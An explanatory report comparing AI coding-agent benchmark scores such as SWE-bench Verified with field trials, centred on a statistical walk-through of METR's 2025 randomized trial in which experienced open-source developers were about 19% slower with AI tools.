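# Field Trials of AI Agents and the Gap Between Benchmark Scores and Real Work

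## What a field trial measures that a benchmark does not

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. Companies and researchers compare agents mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. A field trial is a study of AI on work that people wanted done anyway, or that someone paid for, in or close to the setting where that work is normally done.

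In 2025, benchmarks and field trials gave different impressions of AI's abilities. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the best models early that year could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard benchmark for programming agents. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the same months, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, the best agent's unaided work matched a paid professional's on only 2.5% of projects that year, though that share has since risen. These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

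### How SWE-bench Verified works

Many software projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which contains its files and their history, and a public list of issues, which are mostly bug reports and feature requests. To resolve an issue, a contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer then reviews it and either merges it into the project or rejects it. Careful contributors also add tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

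Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from this public record. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix is about 33 lines long.

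The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, but it does not see the tests. When it finishes editing, a program runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent broke something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

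OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any repair that produces this result passes.

Other tasks in the original set were much less fair. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a setting named "copy" had no effect and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test for that issue requires a warning, in one exact wording, that the setting is deprecated. The project's contributors settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks for such faults, with three programmers on each task, and dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious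 problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified were drawn from the remainder. The screeners estimated that fewer than 10% of those 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. By April 2026 the top score on the Verified set was 93.9%, according to a Hacker News comment by one of the benchmark's creators. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it by then. The benchmark's format is still in use, though, partly because it is also used to train models.

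### Why agents train on tasks of the same form

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. They describe a task as a prompt and a grader, which is typically automatic. One of their standard examples, modeled on SWE-bench Verified, is a repository with a bug and a set of tests.

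The case for automatic grading rests largely on volume. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from Nvidia, describes training a coding agent in batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, so every batch produces 1,024 attempts to grade. Tests can grade them all without human labeling, whereas no panel of maintainers could keep up. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes the open-weight model of the same name, reports building more than 10,000 automatically graded coding environments from real issues in nine programming languages, using fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

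Developers also filter the tasks they use for training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection rewrote or discarded tasks whose descriptions depended on discussions the agent could not see. It also rejected tasks whose tests required something that could not be determined from the description or the repository. This is a reasonable training decision, since an agent learns little from a task it can pass only by luck. But programmers regularly get vague requests that depend on an earlier conversation, and they usually resolve them by asking somebody. Filtering out such requests also removes the situations in which an agent would need to ask.

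The same preference for what is easy to grade affects which jobs have benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management, where they classify 88% of the work as digital, had 1.4% of the tasks. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders' preference for work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to verify.

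### The realism gap

The realism gap is the difference between the conditions in which agents are trained or tested and those in which they are used. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a formula from robotics for the effect of that difference on a score:

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent, ψ_s its score in the simulated setting and ψ_r its score on the same measure in the real one. They trace the loss to four sources: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success. Their worked example is about observation. When researchers gave GPT-5 its instructions in Chinese instead of English, its error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. The model mostly understood the request, but it filled in Chinese values where the tool accepted only English ones.

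For programming agents, the larger difference is probably in how success is defined. Hidden tests check what the code does, but projects also have standards, many of them unwritten, for how it should look and what should come with it. When METR (2025) reviewed agents' pull requests by hand, its staff looked for inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code, as well as missing functionality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests but some make better design trade-offs, a difference that a test suite cannot measure.

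A benchmark agent also submits only once, without the reviewer comments that help a human contributor revise a pull request that falls short. Requirements change during real work as well. The wording of the scikit-learn warning did not exist when the user reported the problem, and a contributor working on the fix would have learned of it in the discussion.

Outside programming, benchmarks more often leave out the client and the cluttered files of a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three collections of professional tasks, including the Remote Labor Index. In all three, the agent works from a single prompt and submits a single result, without the back-and-forth people normally use to find out what a client wants. Two supply only the files the job needs, while the third deliberately adds duplicates and half-finished projects. None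 requires the agent to consider a company's policies or strategy.

Some of these differences make agents look worse on a benchmark than they are. The unfair scikit-learn test did this, because one question to a maintainer would have settled the matter. Trainers have also begun to close part of the gap. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain described newer environments that give the agent a project tracker and a code editor as well as a set of tests. The size of G therefore has to be measured. This is difficult because the formula needs the same measure from the benchmark and the field, and field studies mostly report quantities that no benchmark measures.

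### Three quantities that field studies report

**Change in completion time** is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without, minus one. Becker and colleagues define it as

S = E[T₁] / E[T₀] − 1

where T₁ is the time a task takes when AI is allowed, T₀ is the time it takes when AI is forbidden, and E stands for the average. A value of −50% means that tasks take half as long, and +100% means that they take twice as long. The word "allowed" is important. Programmers in their trial could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to be useless, so S measures the effect of having the option.

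**Acceptance rate** is the share of an agent's proposed changes that a maintainer would merge. It needs a human baseline because maintainers disagree and sometimes reject code that their project accepted years ago. METR therefore reports agents' rates relative to the rate for human-written changes.

**Automation rate** is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The agent works from the client's brief to the finished deliverable without human help.

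A hypothetical task shows how much these measures can differ. A charity records its donations in an open-source program and wants a new feature that produces a yearly statement for each donor, which would take a freelance programmer 100 minutes. An agent's draft passes every hidden test, so a benchmark would count the task as solved. The draft fails on the acceptance rate because the maintainer would not merge it. The agent wrote its own code for formatting dates when the project already had some, and it did not update the manual. The draft also fails on the automation rate, because the charity compares the agent's statement with the freelancer's and finds that long addresses run off the page.

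If the freelancer starts from the agent's draft, she spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 35 reading and trying out the result, and 25 repairing it. The total is 70 minutes instead of 100, a change in completion time of −30%. A programmer who had written most of the software might have added the feature in 50 minutes without the agent. If that programmer still needed 70 minutes with the same agent and the same draft, the change would be +40%.

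Across a hundred tasks like this one, an agent could score 90% on hidden tests and 45% on acceptance, have an automation rate of 5%, and still save the freelancer a third of her time. The automation rate counts a nearly correct job as a failure. Completion time falls when partial work is useful, but it also includes the time spent instructing and checking the agent, which the other two measures leave out.

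### Randomization, control groups and confidence intervals

Comparing task times with and without AI can mislead because people choose when to use it. If a programmer gives the agent all the small fixes and keeps the hard problems for herself, her AI-assisted tasks will be shorter even if the agent saves her no time. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the tasks or people in one group differ systematically from those in the other.

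With randomization, programmers don't choose which tasks they can use AI on. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers first listed the issues they meant to work on, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The issues without AI formed the control group, used to estimate how the other issues would have gone without AI. Because the assignment was random, hard and easy issues should be spread about evenly over both groups. Fixing the list in advance also meant that nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three pull requests or by writing longer code, which is a weakness of studies that count pull requests or lines of code.

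One group can still get a few more hard issues than the other by chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much this could affect the result. The interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose a trial estimates the change in completion time at −30%. An interval from −45% to −10% would strongly suggest a real speedup. If the interval ran from −60% to +15%, the result would be largely inconclusive, because the data would also fit no effect or a slowdown. More tasks generally make the interval narrower.

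The interval does not account for other sources of error, such as unrepresentative volunteers or badly kept time records. It may even omit some of the uncertainty that comes from chance. METR, for instance, calculated its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the reviewed changes at random, but left out the uncertainty in the human baseline it divided by.

Not every question about agents allows for a coin flip, and the evidence from real work comes from several kinds of study:

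- Randomized trials, in which people do tasks with and without AI. Most measure completion time.
- Observational studies of programmers and firms, along with AI companies' records of their own use. These can be far larger than trials, but they are open to selection effects.
- Reviews in which maintainers judge code that agents wrote, which yield an acceptance rate.
- Collections of freelance and professional jobs that agents attempt alone. Some of these yield an automation rate, and others use a scoring rule of their own.

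## The 2025 randomized trial of experienced open-source developers

METR's trial timed programmers on work they had already planned to do. Most earlier experiments on AI and programming either timed people on exercises written for the experiment or counted output such as lines of code. Becker and colleagues collected the data for METR's trial between February and June 2025 and published the results that July.

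### Who took part

METR recruited developers from its professional contacts, online forums and active contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a survey, and METR kept about 20 who had contributed substantially to their project and had time for the study. Several left early for unrelated reasons. METR also stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread cheating. The results cover 16 developers.

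The 16 developers knew their code very well, having worked on their repository for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The repositories included scikit-learn, which also supplies tasks to SWE-bench, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average repository was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, more than twice the SWE-bench average.

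METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A commenter on Bloom's *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* (2025), an essay by a participant, objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. Becker and colleagues had considered bonuses for completed issues, but expected some developers to respond by splitting up their issues or lowering their standards. Hourly pay applied whether or not a developer could use AI, so if it slowed all work by the same proportion, the effect would cancel out in the ratio of average times with and without AI.

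### From a list of issues to a recorded time

Each developer first listed real issues in their own repository. METR asked for at least ten issues per person, preferably of two hours or less, with longer jobs broken into parts. The developer then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. METR ran the simulated coin flip for an issue only after it had both forecasts.

One issue came from stdlib, a general-purpose library for JavaScript. A function that splits text into sentences treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the no-AI group, and the fix took 24 minutes.

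On issues without AI, developers could use search engines but not chatbots or AI autocomplete. On the others, they could use any AI tool. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. METR paid for the subscriptions and trained each developer in a 30-minute call, which ended only when the developer could instruct the agent, accept its edits and undo them. Before the study, 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. The most common model in the screen recordings that METR labeled was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

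For each issue, developers recorded how long they worked before submitting a pull request and how long they spent on changes after a colleague reviewed it. Time spent waiting for the review did not count. The total therefore measures how long it took to produce code that the project would accept, not just code that passes tests.

### Why METR fixed the issues before the coin flip

Because the list of issues was fixed, developers couldn't save their harder issues for AI, and writing more code didn't count as higher productivity. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work on the issues where they were allowed to use AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but a study that measured productivity in lines of code would have reported a gain, even though those issues took longer.

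The list of issues was set, but developers still had some freedom over how much to do on each one, such as how many tests to write. If AI tempted them to do more, some of the extra time would have gone into extra work. One developer described making tedious changes that he might have skipped without AI, while another said that the scope of his issues "is not variable." In METR's exit survey, the developers who reported doing more per issue had a smaller slowdown than the rest. If the extra work had caused the slowdown, one would expect theirs to be larger, though this comparison depends on developers judging their own habits correctly.

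### The main result

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. METR's main estimate is a 19% slowdown with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. When the effect is estimated separately for each developer, about three quarters were slower with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterward they still believed it had.

Simply dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a much larger figure, +34%. METR's preferred figure comes from a regression, a method that estimates how several things together predict an outcome:

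log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the issue and 0 otherwise. The last term, ε, covers everything else that made the issue faster or slower than expected. The regression uses the forecast to predict how long each issue should take, then estimates how many times as long issues took when AI was allowed, compared with other issues with similar forecasts. That factor is e^β. Here β is about 0.17, so the factor is about 1.19 and S, the change in completion time, is +19%.

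The forecasts are useful because they contain information about how difficult the tasks were. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The random assignment also couldn't have affected the forecasts, because the developers made them beforehand.

### From +34% to +19%

Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to luck in the coin flips, which gave the AI group slightly harder issues. This is only part of the explanation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the +19% from METR's published data and then calculated the change in four ways:

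| Type of average | Not adjusted for forecasts | Adjusted for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | +34% | +24% |
| Geometric mean | +23% | +19% |

The columns differ because the issues in the two groups differed in difficulty. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the issues later assigned to the AI group would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106 minutes, a difference of about 9%. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives 1.23, or +23%, close to the +24% from Lijo's full adjustment.

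The rows differ because METR's regression uses logarithms. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, in which one very long task counts for less than in an ordinary average. Suppose four issues would each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, three still take 60 minutes and the fourth takes 240. The ordinary average rises from 60 to 105 minutes, or 75%, while the geometric mean rises only to about 85 minutes, or 41%.

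Something similar but much milder happened in the trial. Times with AI were more spread out than times without it, even after adjusting for forecasts (standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.60 on the log scale). Lijo calculates that this difference alone would raise the +19% estimate to about +23%.

METR defined S as a ratio of ordinary averages, and its regression estimates that ratio correctly only if the spread is the same with and without AI. Strictly, +19% describes the effect on a typical issue, and +24% is the better estimate of the effect on total hours. But with 246 issues, a difference in spread this small could easily be due to chance. Both figures show a slowdown, and neither depends on the unlucky draw that produced the +34%.

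### How certain the slowdown is

The confidence interval is lopsided around +19% because METR calculated it on the log scale. The standard error of β, which measures how much the estimate would vary across repetitions of the trial, is about 0.08. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a range of about 0.015 to 0.33, or +2% to +39% when converted to percentages.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero. The 246 issues came from only 16 people, and issues done by the same person may resemble one another. Lijo used another reasonable method, designed for small numbers of developers, and got an interval that includes zero, from −0.2% to +41.6%. METR's own alternative calculations gave intervals similar to or somewhat wider than its main one.

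The right method depends partly on the question. To estimate the effect on these 16 developers' work, it makes sense to treat the issue as the unit of analysis, because the trial randomized AI use by issue. To generalize to other experienced maintainers, one has to treat the developers as a sample, and 16 volunteers are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

The trial was too small to detect modest effects in either direction. Lijo estimates that a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 issues. In a post on how it had presented the findings, METR (2025) called the slowdown "less statistically robust" than the finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident that it had measured these developers'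 times correctly.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, raised the more basic objection that work on one issue can affect the time taken on another, which the usual statistical methods assume does not happen. METR randomized the issues, but the developers chose the order in which they did them. A developer might be tired by the fourth issue of the day, or get better at using Cursor over the first eight. Recht also objected that METR's regression assumes AI has the same effect on everyone. He would have preferred a plain summary of the average times and their spread.

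The order in which developers worked could have biased the results. If they did their no-AI issues first, while they were fresh, the AI issues would look slow for reasons unrelated to AI. No developer reported working this way, but Becker and colleagues could not see everyone's full schedule and don't rule it out. They also checked for learning effects by leaving out up to the first eight AI issues each developer had completed, and the slowdown was similar.

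The assumption of a common effect matters less, because random assignment allows a fair comparison of averages even if AI helps some people and hinders others. Recht's preferred summary, the ratio of plain averages, would also have made the slowdown look larger, at +34%. Lijo puts the interval around that figure at +9% to +64%.

An average can hide a lot of variation. Developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI speeding up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. Estimates for individual developers are just as imprecise. METR told Bloom that the range for his own work ran from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown.

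### Checks on the data

Becker and colleagues tested whether errors in the records could have produced the slowdown. Developers reported their own hours, which was one possible source of error. For issues with usable screen recordings, METR measured time by the length of the recordings instead. The slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports.

METR also had to estimate the time spent on changes after review for 27 issues that had not been reviewed by the end of the study. It used the average for each group, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To test extreme cases, it assigned an hour to each unreviewed issue in one group and no time to those in the other, then did the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

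Cheating is unlikely to explain the slowdown. METR found that developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labeled recordings of issues where it was forbidden, and at least one use looked accidental. In recordings where AI was allowed, they didn't use it about 16% of the time. Both make the two groups more alike, which would normally shrink any measured speedup or slowdown.

The method of assigning issues made little difference to the estimated slowdown. Early in the study, METR assigned 25 issues with a more complicated scheme instead of independent coin flips. Leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%. Three other versions of the regression, which used different information about the issue or developer, gave similar results.

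Missing issues are harder to dismiss. Developers had promised to complete everything on their lists, but they left seven issues unfinished without AI and six with it. The estimate was +42% among developers who had finished all their no-AI issues and +21% among those who had finished everything. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, including 11 that proved too hard.

Those 11 could have biased the result. If developers gave up on hard issues sooner when they couldn't use AI, the no-AI group would lose some of its longest times, and AI would look slower than it was. Adjusting for forecasts would not correct this if the difficulty became clear only after work had started. METR reviewed the dropped issues and asked the developers about them, and the developers said AI had played no part in their decisions. That is reassuring but depends on their accounts. The uneven split of completed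 issues, 136 to 110, is another reason for some doubt, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### What the result applies to

Randomization makes the comparison fair only for the issues that developers submitted. Bloom did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to write up as neat issues, even though he thought AI might have helped more with them. Other participants said their issues were normal work, but smaller than average. The trial also left out other parts of a maintainer's job, such as reviewing code and discussing designs.

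A similar selection effect may have influenced which developers joined the trial. Those who rely heavily on AI had a reason to decline, because participants had to work without it on half of their issues. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterward that he probably wouldn't join a future round for that reason.

Becker and colleagues did not claim that their participants represent most software developers, or that AI does not help with other kinds of work. They thought AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also left open whether the same developers would be faster with more practice, better prompts or a tool that let the model use much more computation. Their paper examines 21 possible contributors to the slowdown, including the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them.

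The researchers offered the result as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. The evidence is indirect, since completion time depends on how people use a tool as well as on what the tool can do. For example, a developer who spends an hour on a failed attempt with AI before solving the issue by hand might have avoided the lost time by giving up sooner. The trial is much more direct evidence of what happened when skilled people had these tools available for their ordinary work.

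Above all, the result describes early-2025 tools. Developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before models such as Claude 4 Opus were released. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the finding "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in a specific relevant setting." In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

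## Explanations for the slowdown

The slowdown is puzzling partly because the developers didn't have to use AI, so a weak tool should have left their times about the same. A full explanation has to cover both why AI helped them so little and why they kept using it even though it slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown, using screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of issues. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed or missing. Unwritten context appears twice in the table because it both helps the developer and limits the AI.

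| How the factor would work | Evidence for | Unclear | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs time directly | Over-optimism about AI | Trading speed for ease; low-quality first pull requests | |
| Makes the developer faster without AI | Familiarity with the repository; unwritten context | | |
| Limits the AI | Large and complex code; low reliability; unwritten context | Below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for output; weak elicitation | Outdated models |
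| Comes from the experiment itself | | Overuse of AI; unrepresentative issues; extra work with AI; order of work; recruitment bias | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or underuse; dropped issues; choice of time measure; choice of regression |

Most of the factors in the last column are the data checks described above. An unfamiliar editor is also an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Developers mostly used some of the best models available at the time, so the models were not outdated.

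The trial's small size is a bigger problem for this analysis than for the main result. To find out whether AI had different effects on two groups of issues, METR added two terms to its regression:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

X is 1 for issues in one group, such as those the developer knew well, and 0 for the rest. The change in completion time is e^β₁ − 1 when X is 0 and e^(β₁+β₃) − 1 when X is 1, so β₃ measures the difference between the groups. When the groups are equal halves of the data, the standard error of β₃ is roughly double that of the overall effect, or 0.16. If AI had no effect on one half, it would have to slow work on the other half by about 37% for the difference to be statistically significant.

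METR also made many such comparisons, so a few were likely to look meaningful by chance. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single part of it.

### Over-optimism and overuse

Of the five supported factors, only over-optimism explains why developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down. They thought it was saving them time, so they had no reason to stop.

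The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on the issues where they had forecast the largest time savings, of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. If that pattern is real, the developers ranked their issues sensibly but used AI on too many of them.

Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, told the developer productivity newsletter Engineering Enablement how AI can slow developers down. AI often writes documentation or tests correctly on the first try, which tempts people to use it for harder work. After half an hour of failed prompts, a developer has to choose between prompting for another half hour and starting again by hand. Anthony advises setting a time limit beforehand, such as ten minutes for one function.

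According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony's own issues took 38% less time with AI, and only three other developers were faster with it. This is weak evidence for his methods because the developer on his project, GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, completed only five issues with AI and five without. Given how much times varied in the trial, an estimate from ten issues could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

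Some developers may also have kept using AI because it made the work easier. One said it "felt like less effort," although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. The developers thought AI was also making them faster, so they probably weren't knowingly giving up speed for ease.

The experiment may have encouraged developers to overuse AI. In the exit survey, they could say that they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, reports that the developers who chose one of the last two answers accounted for 176 of the 246 issues. Those who had used AI as normal also slowed down, but by less. Overuse might explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

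### Where the time went

METR had people who knew both programming and Cursor label 128 screen recordings of the developers' work, totaling 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the study. They noted what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as reading code, running tests and writing a prompt.

METR then left out recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than 10% of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours. AI was allowed in 44 of the recordings.

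When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, reviewed and cleaned up the AI's output (about 9% of their time), and waited for it (about 4%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

These shares are small, but they could account for most of the slowdown. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. At the rates in the recordings, reviewing would take about 11 minutes and waiting about 5, together 16 of the 19 extra minutes. Prompting and idling would then have taken up most of the time saved on coding and searching.

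Developers disagreed about how much the waiting mattered. One spent the time on Twitter, while another reported "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds." Newman suggests that pauses may also break a developer's concentration, which would help explain the idle time. The labels mark idle time but not its cause, so they can't confirm this.

The recordings probably understate the time lost on failed attempts. METR labeled the shorter recordings first so it could label more of them, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the results. Many developers also didn't record small changes they made after a review. The 9% and 4% therefore come from issues that went better than average.

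### Low reliability

The 13 developers whose Cursor subscriptions METR provided accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's code generations. When they rejected a generation, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve an issue with AI before doing it by hand.

Every developer also reported modifying the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line. Several of their complaints were about style and needless complexity, which the hidden tests of a benchmark like SWE-bench would not detect.

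The low acceptance rate, 44%, does not by itself show that AI wasted time. According to Newman, the figure combines autocomplete suggestions with the work of Cursor's agent. A developer can dismiss a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second or two, but may need many minutes to find out that an agent's changes to several files don't work. The developers' accounts and the recordings are better evidence of how much time developers lost.

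### Familiar, large and old projects

Developers who know a project well can finish many issues quickly without help. That leaves AI less time to save, as in the charity example.

METR tested this using what developers said about each issue before the coin flip. They rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and said whether they would need to look things up. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience, and on those they expected to complete without looking things up. METR considers this moderate evidence. It collected these answers for only about half of the issues, so the comparisons are even less precise than the ones described above.

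The developers' comments support this explanation. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a set of changes) for the first time and thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function in their own project that they "didn't even know existed." But on a specialized part of the code that a developer maintains, one participant said, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

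There is less evidence about large and complex code. One developer asked the AI for a big restructuring and found that it "introduced as many errors as it fixed." Another said that Cursor applied edits incorrectly and changed unrelated parts of a file, and blamed the file's size. Newman notes that the coding tools may have been partly at fault, because some save money and time by limiting how much code they send to the model.

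The projects in the trial ranged from tens of thousands of lines of code to 8 million, so METR could in principle have checked whether the slowdown was greater in larger projects. Its evidence that size matters comes instead from the developers' comments and from earlier trials, in which people worked on small new programs and were faster with AI. Those trials differed from METR's in other ways, including how well the participants knew the code.

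Large, old projects also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. The model lacked this information, which the developers had, and the developer found such things "very hard to give" to it. Another compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code a change belongs.

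All the evidence for this factor comes from such accounts, but it is consistent with a difference between the trial and SWE-bench Verified. Screening for the benchmark removed many tasks that depended on information missing from the issue.

### Too little practice with AI tools

The most common objection to the trial is that its participants were still learning to use AI tools. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these tools, argued that they have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers at the bottom of that curve. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor before the trial.

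Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied that developers in some earlier trials had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants and still got faster. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain why METR's result was different. Nearly all of METR's participants also had experience with prompting, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill before they knew the result. The experts who forecast the outcome knew how few participants had used Cursor and still predicted a speedup.

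The learning-curve explanation could still be right, although these replies show that it was not obvious beforehand. Developers' hours of Cursor use are more direct evidence. METR found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours, counting use both before and during the study. Only one developer seemed to have more experience than that, and this person's issues took about 25% less time with AI.

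Willison cited that developer in support of his view. But after the paper appeared, a second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This person had been slower with AI, and including them among the most experienced users changes the estimate for that group from a 25% speedup to roughly zero.

The data suggest that the slowdown wasn't caused by developers lacking a skill that takes a few weeks to learn, but two developers are too few to show what happens after hundreds of hours of use. Rush acknowledged this and pointed out a problem with studying very experienced users. If people who rely on AI get worse at working without it, AI will appear to speed them up even when they are no faster than before they started using it.

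Rush said more broadly that readers tend to find one factor that matches their own experience and assume it explains the whole slowdown. He thought many factors had contributed. Willison agreed but still picked a favorite, the developers' deep knowledge of their repositories.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and budget so that a test shows what a model can do. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the issues where they could use AI, and its chat on 48%. In ordinary use, these features generated no more than a few thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, a developer could have run many agent attempts at an issue in parallel and had another model choose the best one.

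Becker and colleagues reply that participants in earlier trials also used few tokens and still got faster. As with tool experience, this addresses the difference between the trials but doesn't show what the models of early 2025 could have done with more computation. Better habits might also have helped. When a model begins to repeat itself, Anthony starts a new chat with only a summary of the old one, because irrelevant material in a long conversation seems to confuse the model.

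The objection matters less for measuring the effect of AI as people normally used it than for judging the limits of the models themselves.

### Short issues and withheld tasks

METR's preference for issues of two hours or less could have affected the result in either direction. Short, clearly defined tasks tend to suit AI models, which would favor a speedup, but experts may also need the least help with them. Becker and colleagues don't know which effect was larger.

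At least one developer, Bloom, also withheld projects from the trial where he thought AI might have helped more, so the average effect on all of the developers' work could have been better than a 19% slowdown. Withholding became a bigger problem in METR's second trial, as developers came to expect more from AI.

### Which factors fade as models improve

Becker and colleagues distinguish limits of the AI systems from features of the setting, such as how well developers know their projects and how strict their reviewers are. A new model does not change those features, but they say that more reliable or faster systems could speed up the same developers on the same projects. These two improvements may conflict, since models that reason for longer often give better answers but keep the developer waiting.

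Other factors belong partly to both groups. Repository size is a feature of the setting, but it caused trouble because the AI handled large files and big changes badly, which can improve. An agent may also recover some undocumented context from old code changes and discussions, but somebody has to tell it what only the maintainer knows. Over-optimism comes from people, but overusing a tool wastes less time as the tool gets better.

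Ten of the original developers returned for the second trial in late 2025, again working on their own projects. Their estimated change in completion time with AI was −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. They presumably knew their code at least as well as before, so a real improvement would have come mainly from better tools and more practice with them. The interval includes zero, so AI may have had no effect, though METR thinks the withheld tasks probably made the estimate understate how much AI helped.

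## What developers and experts believed about the speedup

Every group METR asked about its 2025 trial expected AI to save a lot of time, on average. After they finished, the developers still thought it had done so.

| Whose estimate | When they gave it | Average change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers | Before each issue | −24% |
| The same developers | After the study | −20% |
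| 34 economics experts | During the study | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | During the study | −38% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

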